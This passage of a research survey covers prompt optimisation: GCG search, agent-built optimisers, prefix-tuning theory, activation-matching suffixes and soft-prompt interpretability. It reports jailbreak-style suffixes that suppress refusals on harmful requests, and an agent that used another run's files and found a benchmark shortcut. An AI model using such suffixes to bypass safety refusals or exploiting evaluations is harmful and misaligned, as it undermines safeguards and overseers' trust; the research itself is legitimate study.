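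The agents relied heavily on the library of earlier methods. When Claude started with GCG alone, its lowest training loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole library. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 6.03 and 1.06. Both agents had internet access in the GCG-only runs, and Claude used it to find a published method called Probe Sampling, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings. GPT-5.5 also found the files of a Claude run on the same computers and tried to build on them, so the researchers stopped it and resumed from an earlier point. Most of the agents' progress came from recombining and tuning known methods. The few new ideas were mainly ways to escape local optima, such as replacing random tokens when a search stalls.

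GPT-5.5 also found a shortcut within eight attempts. Since the input has room for 15 tokens and the target has only ten, the search can start from an input that already contains the target, and language models readily repeat text in their input. This gave a test loss of 0.04, lower than any real search achieved. The researchers excluded the shortcut because it does not improve the optimiser, but it shows that random targets don't rule out every shortcut and that much better inputs exist than the best searches find.

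Other equal-budget tests suggest that agents have less of an advantage when they can only adjust settings. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave nine methods 24 hours of computing each to improve the training of a small language model. An agent running Opus 4.6, which could edit the training code freely, scored 0.9770 (lower is better). TPE, a standard statistical tuner, scored 0.9768, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. A hybrid scored best, at 0.9739. It used the evolutionary optimiser CMA-ES, which shared its mean, step size and covariance matrix with Opus.

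In *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026), a language model's apparent advantage at tuning came from the good default settings it started with. Ordinary search caught up within a few evaluations when it started from the same defaults. The *Claudini* agents also had a good starting point, but unlike Optuna, they could combine methods.

### Making each step cheaper

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, tried to save computation by replacing GCG's backward pass with a prediction. They ran GCG on training prompts and recorded the gradients together with the activations $h$ at an intermediate layer. They then fitted a linear formula that estimates the gradient from these activations:

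$$\nabla L \approx A h + b$$

During the search, the program computes $h$ and multiplies it by $A$. The rest of GCG stays the same.

With this change, GCG processed prompts 1.5 to 3 times as fast at a similar success rate. On one set of requests, it succeeded 19.4% of the time against Llama 2, compared with 17.2% for ordinary GCG and 8.1% for random tokens with no search.

Reducing the computation needed for gradients would probably help little in the *Claudini* benchmark. Computing a gradient takes as many operations as three forward passes, while a round of GCG usually tests 512 candidates, so even eliminating the gradient computation would save less than 1% of the operations. It would reduce the operations in a round by a factor of 1.5 only if the round tested just six candidates. The reported speedup presumably comes from smaller rounds or from delays not included in an operation count.

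Predicting gradients saves more time when the search changes the embeddings directly, because the search then has no candidates to test. For a single step on Qwen3-4B, prediction raised successes per second from 0.65 to 4.11, although the success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%. With more steps, the errors seem to accumulate. After ten steps on Qwen2.5-3B, the search succeeded 72.1% of the time with exact gradients and 18.7% with predicted ones. The method therefore seems unsuitable for soft prompts, which often need thousands of steps.

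The formula also needs refitting for each new model or type of target. In one embedding experiment, fitting took 159 to 260 seconds, so the formula saved time overall only after 1,280 to 2,113 inputs.

### Soft prompts, readable text and real tasks

The *Claudini* benchmark can't rank soft prompts, because every method has to finish with real tokens. Readability doesn't count towards the score. Since each search has a single target, the benchmark also doesn't test whether an input still works on new examples of a task. The method that lowers a loss fastest may not be the best one for learning a task. For example, Black-Box Tuning beat gradient descent when there were only a few training examples.

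Comparisons between prompts are also noisy on real tasks. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six methods that write readable prompts, using seven tasks, five models and a limit of 250 calls per run to the model being prompted. On a set of graduate-level questions, a score based on ten questions has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so a worse prompt can easily look better. Testing on more questions reduces the noise but leaves fewer rounds. With two new prompts per round, their own method, BudgetAPO, can run 11 rounds with ten questions or four rounds with 25. It uses the first 16 calls to measure how much scores vary on the task, then uses that measurement to choose the number of questions.

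BudgetAPO had the best average score on all five models. Its overall average was 63.5, compared with 61.5 for OPRO, 59.9 for GEPA and 59.0 for the starting prompt, "You are a helpful assistant." GEPA returned this prompt unchanged in 86% of its runs, because its initial validation can use up several hundred calls. GEPA's developers tested it with a far larger budget, so this result reflects the small budget more than the quality of its revisions. The budget doesn't count calls to the language model that writes the new prompts. The second-best method varied with the model being prompted, and every method that came second on one model came fourth or worse on another.

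## What can an optimised input make a model do, and what is beyond it?

A better search helps only if a suitable input exists. Theorists have reached two seemingly conflicting conclusions about what an input can do. One is that it can change a frozen model only in limited ways. The other is that the right input can make a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, compute almost anything.

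### How a prefix changes attention

The limit concerns attention, which averages vectors from different positions using weights that add up to one. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) worked out how a trained prefix affects these weights.

Suppose that a position gives 60% of its attention to "salad" and 40% to "tomato". A prefix vector that attracts half of the attention leaves 30% for "salad" and 20% for "tomato". The ratio is still three to two. No prefix can change it within that layer, because the model scores each word separately and the prefix only adds one more score to the total. If the prefix takes a share $a$ of the attention, the layer's output at that position changes from $t$ to

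$$t' = (1-a)\,t + a\,W s$$

where $s$ is the prefix vector and $W$ is a frozen matrix. The prefix pulls the output towards $Ws$, which is the same whatever the text is about. The text affects only the strength of the pull. Several prefix vectors can in principle pull in several directions, but in the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the split of attention among the vectors hardly varied with the text. Fine-tuning has no such restriction because it can change the matrices that produce the scores.

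Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers that they trained on lists of digits.

| Tasks in training | Task for the prefix | Accuracy with prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sort in ascending order | Sort in descending order | 0% |
| Sort ascending, sort descending, add one, add two | Any one of the four | 90–98% |
| The same four | Sort ascending, then add one | 93% |
| The same four | Count how often each digit occurs | 1% |

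Full fine-tuning taught the ascending sorter to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. The ascending sorter attends to the smallest digits first, and a prefix can't reverse that. Without a prefix, nothing in the input indicated which of the four tasks the four-task model should do, so it did each about a quarter of the time. The model in the last two rows had 40 layers, although two are enough to solve the counting task exactly. Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix can select or combine skills that a model already has, but can't teach it a new one. A large language model has far more skills to combine than these models did, so a prefix may be able to make it do much more, even under the same limit.

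### From one layer to many

The equation describes a single layer that receives the same text vectors as before. The pull changes the next layer's input, so attention ratios can change there. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly changed the attention patterns of large language models but still performed badly, and questions whether fixed attention is the reason. This is consistent with the equation, because a prefix that takes half of the attention changes the pattern considerably without changing any ratio in that layer. A more practical weakness may be that the prefix and the text split the attention, so the prefix's share tends to shrink as the text gets longer.

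Studies of written prompts suggest that their combined effect over many layers is more complicated than adding a constant vector to the activations. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave six models the same texts or images under different instructions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They then looked for a formula to convert the activations under one instruction into those under the other. A formula that combined adding a constant vector, rotating, and scaling everything equally accounted for much of the change. But they needed an affine map, which can also mix and stretch the dimensions unequally, to nearly recover how the new instruction grouped the texts or images.

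The effect also varies from token to token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt asking for sycophantic answers changed the activations strongly at some tokens of the answer and barely at others. Steering vectors usually make the same change at every token.

### Transformers that a prompt can fully control

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) prove in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that a prefix can make a single attention head with suitable weights approximate any continuous function of an input vector of length 1. An attention head is the unit that computes one set of attention weights. The head's own weights stay the same for every function, and only the prefix changes.

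Each prefix vector stores a location $p_k$ and a value $v_k$, which is the target function's output at that location. The head compares the input $x$ with all the stored locations and averages the values, giving more weight to nearby locations:

$$f(x) \approx \frac{\sum_k e^{\lambda\, x \cdot p_k}\, v_k}{\sum_k e^{\lambda\, x \cdot p_k}}$$

The number $\lambda$ controls how quickly a location's influence fades with distance. More locations and a larger $\lambda$ make the approximation more accurate. In the construction, $\lambda$ multiplies part of each prefix vector, so functions that change abruptly, which need a larger $\lambda$, also need prefix vectors with larger norms. Petrov and colleagues suggest that this explains why trained prefix vectors tend to have larger norms than token embeddings.

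For functions of a whole sequence of $T$ vectors, they need $T+2$ layers. An earlier proof in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) needed far more, because its transformer in effect stored every possible function in advance. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2025) goes beyond continuous functions and proves that one transformer of finite size can compute any computable function, given the right prompt.

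These proofs are compatible with the limit on attention because they assume frozen weights chosen to suit the prefix. In the 2024 construction, the head that approximates the function attends only to the prefix, so it never needs a new ratio of attention between words. When the task requires information from several positions, other layers with fixed weights collect it. The ascending sorter had no such layers. Petrov and colleagues think it highly unlikely that ordinary training would produce their full construction.

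Specially designed weights may not be necessary, though. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) extends this kind of result to a very simple transformer with one attention layer and random weights. But random weights are no closer than designed ones to those of a trained language model, so it remains unclear which functions a prompt can make a trained model compute.

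The proofs also don't show that the right prompt is short or easy to find. In the 2024 proof, the prefix length that guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ grows as

$$\varepsilon^{-(4m^2 + 14m + 10)}$$

for vectors of $m+1$ numbers. The smallest case the theorem covers is nine numbers, where the exponent is 378. Halving the error then multiplies the guaranteed length by $2^{378}$, or about $10^{114}$. When one trains the weights instead, the number of parameters typically grows as $\varepsilon^{-m}$, so halving the error multiplies it by 256. A much shorter prefix may well be enough, since Petrov and colleagues don't claim that their bound is tight. A review, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), notes that their proof comes with no experiments and doesn't imply that training could find such a prefix in practice.

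### A prompt as evidence

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) addresses this question using Bayesian statistics. A model is trained on many tasks, and each token in its input is evidence about which task the model must do now. A good prompt is therefore a sequence of tokens that indicates the intended task.

The paper uses coin flips as a test case. Suppose that a model has seen many sequences of flips, each from a different coin, and that every chance of heads between 0% and 100% was equally common. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the best prediction for the next flip is

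$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{h+1}{h+t+2}$$

A prompt with 79 heads and 19 tails brings the predicted chance of heads to 80%, and a few more flips will hardly change it, because the prompt has already selected one coin out of all those in training.

Now suppose that every new sequence comes from one of two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. Before any flips, the right prediction is a 50% chance of heads, so the prompt must contain as many heads as tails.

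| Flips after the prompt | Best prediction for the two coins | Model without prompt | Model with 2 heads and 2 tails as prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One head | 68% | 67% | 57% |
| Ten heads | 80% | 92% | 81% |

Without a prompt, the model's prediction is nearly right after one head but too high after ten. The prompt corrects the prediction after ten heads but makes the one after a single head worse. No sequence of flips makes both predictions right, because no sequence is evidence that the chance of heads is either 20% or 80% and nothing in between.

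A soft prompt need not match any sequence of coin flips, so it can put the network into internal states that no real sequence would produce. In the paper's experiments, soft prompts consistently improved predictions on the target task and could even steer untrained networks, but they could not make the model predict the two coins optimally. Fine-tuning is less constrained because it can change how the model updates its internal state after each flip.

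Real language models also have trouble when a prompt contradicts what they learned in training. Kirsanov and colleagues gave models worked examples with consistently swapped emotion labels, such as joyful sentences labelled "Anger". The models then scored poorly on both the swapped and the original labels. Their activations at the last token separated the emotions about as well as with correct labels, so the models seem to have recognised the categories but failed to connect them to the new words. These were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

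### Why capacity is not control

A single input vector can encode many tokens of text. In LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, each input vector consists of 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. Specifying one of the model's 32,000 tokens takes about 15 bits, so a vector could in principle hold about 4,400 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues (2025) compressed more than 1,500 tokens into one vector.

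Petrov and colleagues compared a free vector with real tokens on the same model. Prompting it with each of the 32,000 tokens gave 24,426 different continuations. They found 46,812 different ten-token continuations by varying a single free vector instead, and they did not search exhaustively.

Making a model produce a particular text is much easier than controlling its answers to questions that vary. At 15 bits per answer, a rule that assigns an arbitrary one-token answer to each of 32,000 one-token questions takes 480,000 bits, which is about seven times what the vector can hold. Petrov and colleagues prove that one vector can specify any such rule, but only in a transformer whose vectors have as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens. The vector is then a list of all the answers, in which the model looks up the right one, so someone who already has the answers does not need to train anything.

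The prompt "Answer in Spanish" is only a few tokens long, but it affects the answers to any number of questions because the model already knows Spanish. How much an input can control a model therefore depends much more on what the model can already do than on how much information the input can store.

### Reproducing a steering vector with tokens

In a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar tested whether an input can have the same effect as a steering vector. An input might not, because a steering vector can push activations into states that no text produces.

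To make a steering vector for German, Akar ran matching German and English texts through a model and averaged the difference in their activations. The method, called ActGCG, first adds this vector at four layers while the model reads a question, and records the resulting activations $t$. It then removes the vector and searches for a suffix $s$, placed after the question, that produces the same activations:

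$$L(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{p} \lVert h_{\ell,p}(s) - t_{\ell,p} \rVert^2$$

Here $h_{\ell,p}(s)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $p$ when the suffix $s$ is present. The positions cover the formatting tokens between the user's text and the model's answer, which are the same for every question. The search is ordinary greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) with this new loss, run for 250 rounds on a 20-token suffix.

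Akar optimised a separate suffix for each of 30 English questions on four small models. The suffixes produced German answers for 86.7% of the questions on Gemma-2-2B, 96.7% on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and 100% on Llama-3.2-3B. On Gemma, the suffixes did almost as well as the steering vector itself, which reached 90% when applied at the same positions. GCG with a German sentence as its target reached 36.7% on Gemma and 83.3% on Qwen3-1.7B, but Akar tried only one target sentence.

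Conversely, Akar derived a steering vector from the suffixes by averaging the changes they caused in Gemma's activations. This vector produced German answers 80% of the time.

Placing the optimised tokens before the question worked less well, with a best result of 66.7% on Gemma. A possible reason, in theory, is that the constant pull Petrov and colleagues describe does not apply to soft prompts placed after the text, because the model computes the prompts' inner activations from that text. Nobody has tested whether this explains Akar's result.

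A suffix for one question is of limited use, so Akar also trained a single suffix for each model on 20 questions at once. These suffixes produced German answers to 73.3% of new questions on Gemma, 80% on Qwen3-1.7B and 96.7% on Llama. The table shows how often they worked on other models, using the 20 training questions.

| Trained on | Tested on | German answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-1.1-2B | 65% |
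| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 95% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B | 95% |

Transfer to larger models was clearly worse. It improved much more when GPT-5.5 rewrote the Gemma suffix as fluent text halfway through the search, and the finished suffix worked on Gemma-2-9B for all 30 new questions. A fluent suffix may just be a request for German that any model can follow, in which case its transfer has little to do with matching activations.

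### A weaker result for refusal

Akar's other target was refusal. The steering vector came from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and Akar reversed it to push the model away from refusing. Two checks were run on the model's answers to 22 harmful requests. One searched for stock refusal phrases, and the stricter one used a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark to judge whether the answer was harmful.

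| Model | Method | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ActGCG | 90.9% | 27.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | GCG | 36.4% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ActGCG | 90.9% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GCG | 100% | 50.0% |

ActGCG almost always succeeds according to the first judge, but fails more often than not according to the classifier. Its success rate under the classifier is still higher than the 4.5–13.6% measured on the four models without a suffix. The comparison with GCG is inconclusive because ActGCG succeeded on more requests than GCG on Gemma (six against three) but fewer on Qwen (nine against eleven).

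Part of the weakness comes from the steering vector. The vector reached only 50% by the classifier when applied directly to Gemma at the same strength, compared with 81.8% by the phrase test. The search matched the target activations about as closely for refusal as for German. Akar suggests that the vector may capture avoiding refusal phrases more than complying, so a close match to it doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour.

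Suffixes trained on many requests at once also transferred poorly to other models. In seven of ten tests, the classifier labelled at most 10% of the answers as harmful, and the highest rate was 40%.

### What the restriction to tokens costs

Akar also optimised soft suffixes of 20 free vectors on the same loss. Their best possible loss is never higher than with tokens, so the comparison indicates how much is lost by restricting the suffix to tokens. This table shows how often the answers were in German for steering vectors of two strengths.

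| Model | Strength | Tokens | Soft suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 53.3% | 96.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 96.7% | 70.0% |

At strength 1, the soft suffixes did much better than the token suffixes. The gap on Gemma probably overstates how much worse tokens are, because the search may not have found the best ones. When Akar ran the same token search at higher numerical precision, the rate rose from 53.3% to 70%, although chance can cause differences of that size.

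At strength 2, the soft suffix did worse than the token suffixes on Qwen because the model often returned an empty answer. Akar suspects that the stronger target drove the activations to extremes that the model could not turn into text. The token suffixes may have been protected from this because they could not match an extreme target exactly. The soft suffix therefore bounds the loss but not the rate of German answers.

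Akar then tried to turn the soft suffixes into text by projection, but none of the resulting suffixes produced a single German answer.

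## Why are optimised prompts unreadable, and can a model explain them?

Akar's projected suffixes failed as prompts, and the tokens nearest to a trained vector usually fail to describe it, too. The blog post *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) describes a soft prompt that made Gemma 3 4B answer concisely. The nearest tokens included "London", a Bengali word for "of individuals" and a Korean word for "became". Even these weren't close to the trained vectors, with a cosine similarity of about 0.09, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

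The tokens nearest to a soft prompt can form a clear sentence that has nothing to do with what the prompt does. This is more misleading than gibberish, because readers can tell that gibberish explains nothing.

### One reading, many vectors

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts to be misleading in this way. They picked a task, such as sorting news articles by topic, and an irrelevant text with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$. They then added a penalty to the task's loss $L(P)$ for moving away from the embeddings of that text:

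$$L'(P) = L(P) + \frac{\gamma}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert P_i - E(t_i) \rVert^2$$

Each search started at the embeddings of the irrelevant text, so it only had to find a good solution nearby. With $\gamma$ at 0.01, the soft prompts usually still projected to that text.

The experiment used GPT-2 Large, five classification tasks and 62 irrelevant texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random passages from a large text collection. The table compares the results with those of soft prompts of the same length trained without the penalty. Overlap is the share of words that the projected prompt and the chosen text have in common.

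| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five labels | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One soft prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy while its nearest tokens formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another labelled film reviews about as well as usual, though its nearest tokens formed a line of C++ code. Khashabi and colleagues call this mismatch "prompt waywardness".

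Reading the nearest tokens fails because many different vectors have the same nearest token. In the toy table from earlier sections, token D is at (0.9, 0.9), and the best vector for the toy loss, (2, 2), projects to D. If a different task had (3, 1) as its best vector, that vector would also project to D. Khashabi and colleagues prove that infinitely many vectors project to each token under any ordinary measure of distance.

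This alone doesn't explain why a good film-review prompt exists so close to a line of code. The likely reason is that a soft prompt has many adjustable numbers. Fourteen vectors for the smallest GPT-2 contain 10,752 numbers, and all of them can shift slightly without changing the nearest tokens. The network's layers can turn these small shifts into large differences in output. Khashabi and colleagues argue that deeper networks do this more effectively, which fits their results. The smallest GPT-2 lost 1.2% of its accuracy when the prompt had to match an irrelevant text, while the largest lost only 0.2%. When the prompt was only four tokens long, however, its overlap with the text fell below 60%.

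Starting from a correct description of the task didn't help either. Soft prompts that projected to the true instruction lost 1.6% of their accuracy on average, compared with 1.4% for the irrelevant texts. This is less surprising for GPT-2, which could barely follow written instructions. But Hou and colleagues used a model that could follow the original instruction, and their optimised vectors still projected to that instruction even though they greatly improved the model.

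The penalty experiment shows that misleading soft prompts exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. The nearest tokens can also contain traces of the task. In one published example, "passive sheep" in the irrelevant text became "terrible sheep", and "terrible" is one of the five labels for film reviews.

In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), researchers trained one to three vectors to help a model that processes both images and text find objects in pictures, then replaced each vector with its nearest token and tested the result as a prompt. The tokens kept about a third of the vectors' improvement on six of eight image collections and did worse than no prompt on the other two. Even where the tokens helped, they explained little, because training had started from the embedding of a space character and the nearest tokens stayed close to it.

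### Gibberish that works like a sentence

Hard prompts found by search are often unreadable too, even though people can see the same tokens that the model receives. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) asked how closely an unreadable prompt could reproduce the effect of an ordinary one.

They started with a readable prompt $r$, such as "Describe the star formation process", and had the chat model Vicuna-7B write 100 responses to it. They then searched for a prompt $t$ with a similar distribution of responses, as measured by KL divergence:

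$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, t) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim p(\cdot \mid r)}\big[\log p(d \mid r) - \log p(d \mid t)\big]$$

Here $d$ is a response to the readable prompt. The first term doesn't depend on $t$, so the search can ignore it and simply look for tokens that make the 100 responses as likely as possible:

$$L(t) = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} \log p(d_i \mid t)$$

Melamed and colleagues minimised this log loss with greedy coordinate gradient. The search requires only the responses, not the readable prompt. For comparison, they gave GPT-4 the same responses and asked it to guess the prompt.

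For the question about stars, GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. The search found a string of word fragments, some in Cyrillic, that ended in "cation of stars efect" and had a divergence of only 4.4. Spread over a 200-token response, a divergence of 4.4 would make each token about 2% less likely than under the original prompt, compared with about 8% for 16.3.

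The search worked best when it started from GPT-4's guess. Over 100 prompts, its result was then closer to the original than the guess was 92% of the time, compared with only 54% when the search started from arbitrary tokens. GPT-4 couldn't test and revise its guesses, so this comparison doesn't show that gibberish can do something that readable text can't.

Searches produce gibberish partly because the loss doesn't reward readable text and very few token sequences are readable. Of the 32,000 tokens in Vicuna's vocabulary, about 15,000 never appeared in a sample of English text. Only about 0.2% of all possible ten-token prompts avoid those tokens, and nearly all of these would still be nonsense. When Melamed and colleagues removed the 15,000 tokens from the search, the prompts matched the originals about as well as before. They contained fewer odd characters but were not necessarily clearer.

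The strange tokens in an optimised prompt, and not just recognisable words such as "stars", affect the model's response. Melamed and colleagues tested this by replacing single tokens with a marker for unknown text, which generally changed the responses more for optimised prompts than for readable ones. Ordinary sentences are redundant, so a model can often guess a missing word from the others.

Optimised prompts don't always depend on word order. On the Pythia models, shuffling the tokens nearly always did less damage to the optimised prompt than to the original. On Mistral-7B, it did more damage to the optimised prompt about three-quarters of the time, and on Vicuna there was no clear difference.

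The optimised prompts also transferred to other models. GPT-4 judged whether each response answered the original prompt, and gave the top rating to 71% of responses from Vicuna-7B, the model used in the search. The rate was 75% for Gemini Pro, 62% for GPT-4 and 36% for Claude 3 Haiku, all commercial models of 2023 and 2024. A capable model may work out the request from the recognisable words that the prompts often retained from GPT-4's guesses. Among the Pythia models, where the search had started from arbitrary tokens, prompts transferred well from larger models to smaller ones but poorly from smaller to larger.

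### The cost of readable prompts

Requiring prompts to be readable, like restricting them to real tokens, can't lower the best possible loss. How much it raises the loss in practice depends on the model, the task and the measure of readability.

In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that an interpretable prompt must be readable and its text must reflect what the prompt does. Rewarding a soft prompt for having readable nearest tokens would not be enough, since Khashabi and colleagues had shown that such tokens can be fluent but irrelevant. Patel and colleagues therefore optimised real tokens with the reinforcement-learning method RLPrompt, using perplexity to measure readability. They rewarded accuracy on film reviews and penalised high perplexity. They used DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2, to label the reviews and the larger GPT-2 XL to measure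 perplexity.

| Tokens | What the search rewarded | Accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Accuracy only | 81% | "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" |
| 5 | Accuracy and low perplexity | 71% | "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely" |
| 5 | Low perplexity only | 50% | "Site Style Set Style :" |
| 15 | Accuracy only | 78% | Unrelated nouns such as "Platform" and "Weapons" |
| 15 | Accuracy and low perplexity | 69% | "Site", "Manager" and "State", each repeated |
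| 15 | Low perplexity only | 50% | "Options" followed by repetitions of "Info" |

The perplexity penalty lowered accuracy by nine or ten points, and the prompts were still unreadable. The search satisfied the penalty by repeating words. A language model assigns a high probability to a word that has just appeared several times in a row, so "Info Info Info" scores well without meaning anything. The 50% results are no better than guessing and don't measure the trade-off, because nothing in those searches favoured accurate prompts.

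A second test, on rewriting reviews in a different style, went somewhat better. The penalty lowered the score for preserving content by about 10%, and more of the prompt's words were recognisable, but they still didn't form a coherent instruction. With a stronger penalty, the search improved only the perplexity.

Patel and colleagues call the trade-off fundamental, but their evidence comes from one search method and a very small model. They also tried PEZ on yes-or-no questions with T5-small. The PEZ prompt scored 38%, the same as no prompt, while a soft prompt scored 62%. These scores add up to 100%, as they would if one prompt made the model always answer "yes" and the other always "no", so the test is probably weak evidence about readability.

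On Vicuna, a more capable model, Melamed and colleagues also found that adding a fluency penalty to their search gave a worse match to the original prompt 70% of the time. But the more fluent prompts still beat GPT-4's guesses in 81% of cases. Requiring readable prompts can also reduce performance only slightly when the model follows instructions well, as GEPA's average lead over reinforcement learning suggests.

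### Asking the model what its soft prompt means

Instead of looking for readable vectors, one can ask the model to put the vectors into words. Projection examines each vector separately, before the model has processed any of them. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, use the model's activations instead. Their method, InSPEcT, has four steps:

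1. Run the model on the soft prompt and record the activations at one layer.
2. Start a second run on a text that contains a few descriptions of other tasks, such as "Identify the type of this email: spam or not spam", followed by one "x" for each vector in the soft prompt.
3. At a chosen layer of this second run, replace the activations at the x's with the recorded ones.
4. Let the model continue the text.

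For a soft prompt trained on film reviews, the model continued with "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The best descriptions included all the correct labels. Relevant labels still appeared when Ramati and colleagues left out the example descriptions, so the examples seem to have influenced mainly the format. The descriptions became more accurate as the soft prompts got better at their tasks, and longer soft prompts were easier to describe. The method didn't work well on the fifth task, classifying the type of answer a question needs, where the soft prompts also performed poorly.

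InSPEcT also depends heavily on which pair of layers is used. A model with 32 layers has 1,024 possible pairs, and Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) report in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* that most of them produce nonsense. They chose a pair by comparing the outputs with known task descriptions. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar soft prompt has no such description and must rely on a pair chosen on other tasks, which may not work.

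A variation of the method can reveal some of a soft prompt's flaws. Ramati and colleagues trained soft prompts on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Some words in SNLI happen to occur more often with one label than with the others, so a model can learn to rely on these words instead of the sentences' meaning. When the model was prompted to describe which features it used, its descriptions included these words more often as training went on. The model also tended to overuse the associated label when its description contained such a word, but not when the description contained none. This is a correlation, and they did not test whether the words in the descriptions caused the errors.

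A simpler approach is to put the soft prompt in the input and ask the model what it means, but the soft prompt then also affects the answer. In *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, when the model was asked about a soft prompt trained to produce Spanish answers, it described the prompt in Spanish. It gave replies such as "Rewrite." when asked about the one trained for concise answers.

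Training the vectors inside a sentence largely solved this. The four vectors filled the blank in phrases such as "Be ___" and "You should ___", instead of being placed directly before the user's message. When the model was asked about the resulting soft prompts, its answers were "Be concise" and "Please respond in Spanish". The surrounding words already mark the phrase as an instruction, so the vectors only need to supply its content. The new soft prompt for concise answers also reproduced the target behaviour slightly better, removing 99% of the KL divergence from it, compared with 97% for the old one.

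This may also explain why models can describe some of the new words that Hewitt and colleagues trained, since those words appeared in ordinary requests from the start. Hewitt and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

The blog post also reports a test on a behaviour with no obvious wording. A steering vector made the model write like a brooding literary narrator, and soft prompts were trained to imitate the effect. The soft prompt trained inside sentences imitated it less well than the ordinary one (removing 66% of the divergence, against 76%), but the model described that prompt more clearly. One description, "Emulate J.G. Ballard", is usable as an instruction. Another was to channel the voice of an author who does not seem to exist.

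Context can help even when the training used no such sentences. *Your Model Already Knows* describes a small experiment in which soft prompts made a model add or multiply two numbers. When asked about the vectors alone, the model produced fragments of Hebrew and Greek. All 40 vectors from the four soft prompts had the same nearest token, a rare musical symbol. But when the researchers put the vectors before a pair of numbers, as in training, the model could often name the operation. For example, it described one soft prompt as "Multiply 53 by 93", although it often got the product wrong when asked about the soft prompt in other ways.

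The model could do a task well and still describe it badly. With the soft prompt for adding single digits, it gave the right answer 96% of the time but often described the task as continuing a sequence. The experiment also lacks a comparison with what the model would say about the same numbers without the soft prompt. This matters because a pair of numbers may already suggest arithmetic.

### Using a description as a prompt

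A fluent description may be wrong. One way to check is to use it in place of the soft prompt. For a trained word, this means putting its description into the same sentence and comparing the answers. "Be concise" and "Respond in Spanish" need little testing, because they match the instructions the soft prompts were trained from. The blog post reports no such test for "Emulate J.G. Ballard". Ramati and colleagues say their descriptions are not meant to replace the soft prompt.

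Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to read a soft prompt of 20 vectors and write an instruction for the same task. They used 539 training tasks, each with its own soft prompt and instructions written by people. For each new task, the model wrote ten instructions, and the researchers kept the one that worked best on labelled examples.

The chosen translations scored 0.22 on average for overlap with the correct outputs, compared with about 0.7 for the soft prompts. They kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance, while descriptions from InSPEcT kept 13%. About 84% of the translations did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task. The translations also worked on GPT-4o mini, a model from a different developer, as expected of ordinary text.

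The 32% partly reflects the limits of written instructions. On the training tasks, human-written instructions scored only about 0.2, and a quarter of the translations matched or beat the human-written instruction for their task. Even a perfect translation would therefore fall far short of the soft prompt. The soft prompt may encode details that the instructions leave out, such as the exact form of the expected answer, which strongly affects a score based on overlapping words.

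Many translations were partly right. For a task about whether one event could cause another, the translator gave the correct labels, "plausible" and "not plausible", but described the subject as plot holes in a story. For a task that gave each film review one of five labels, it wrote an instruction for sorting invitations and retweets. These errors are harder to spot than gibberish because the sentences are fluent and specific.

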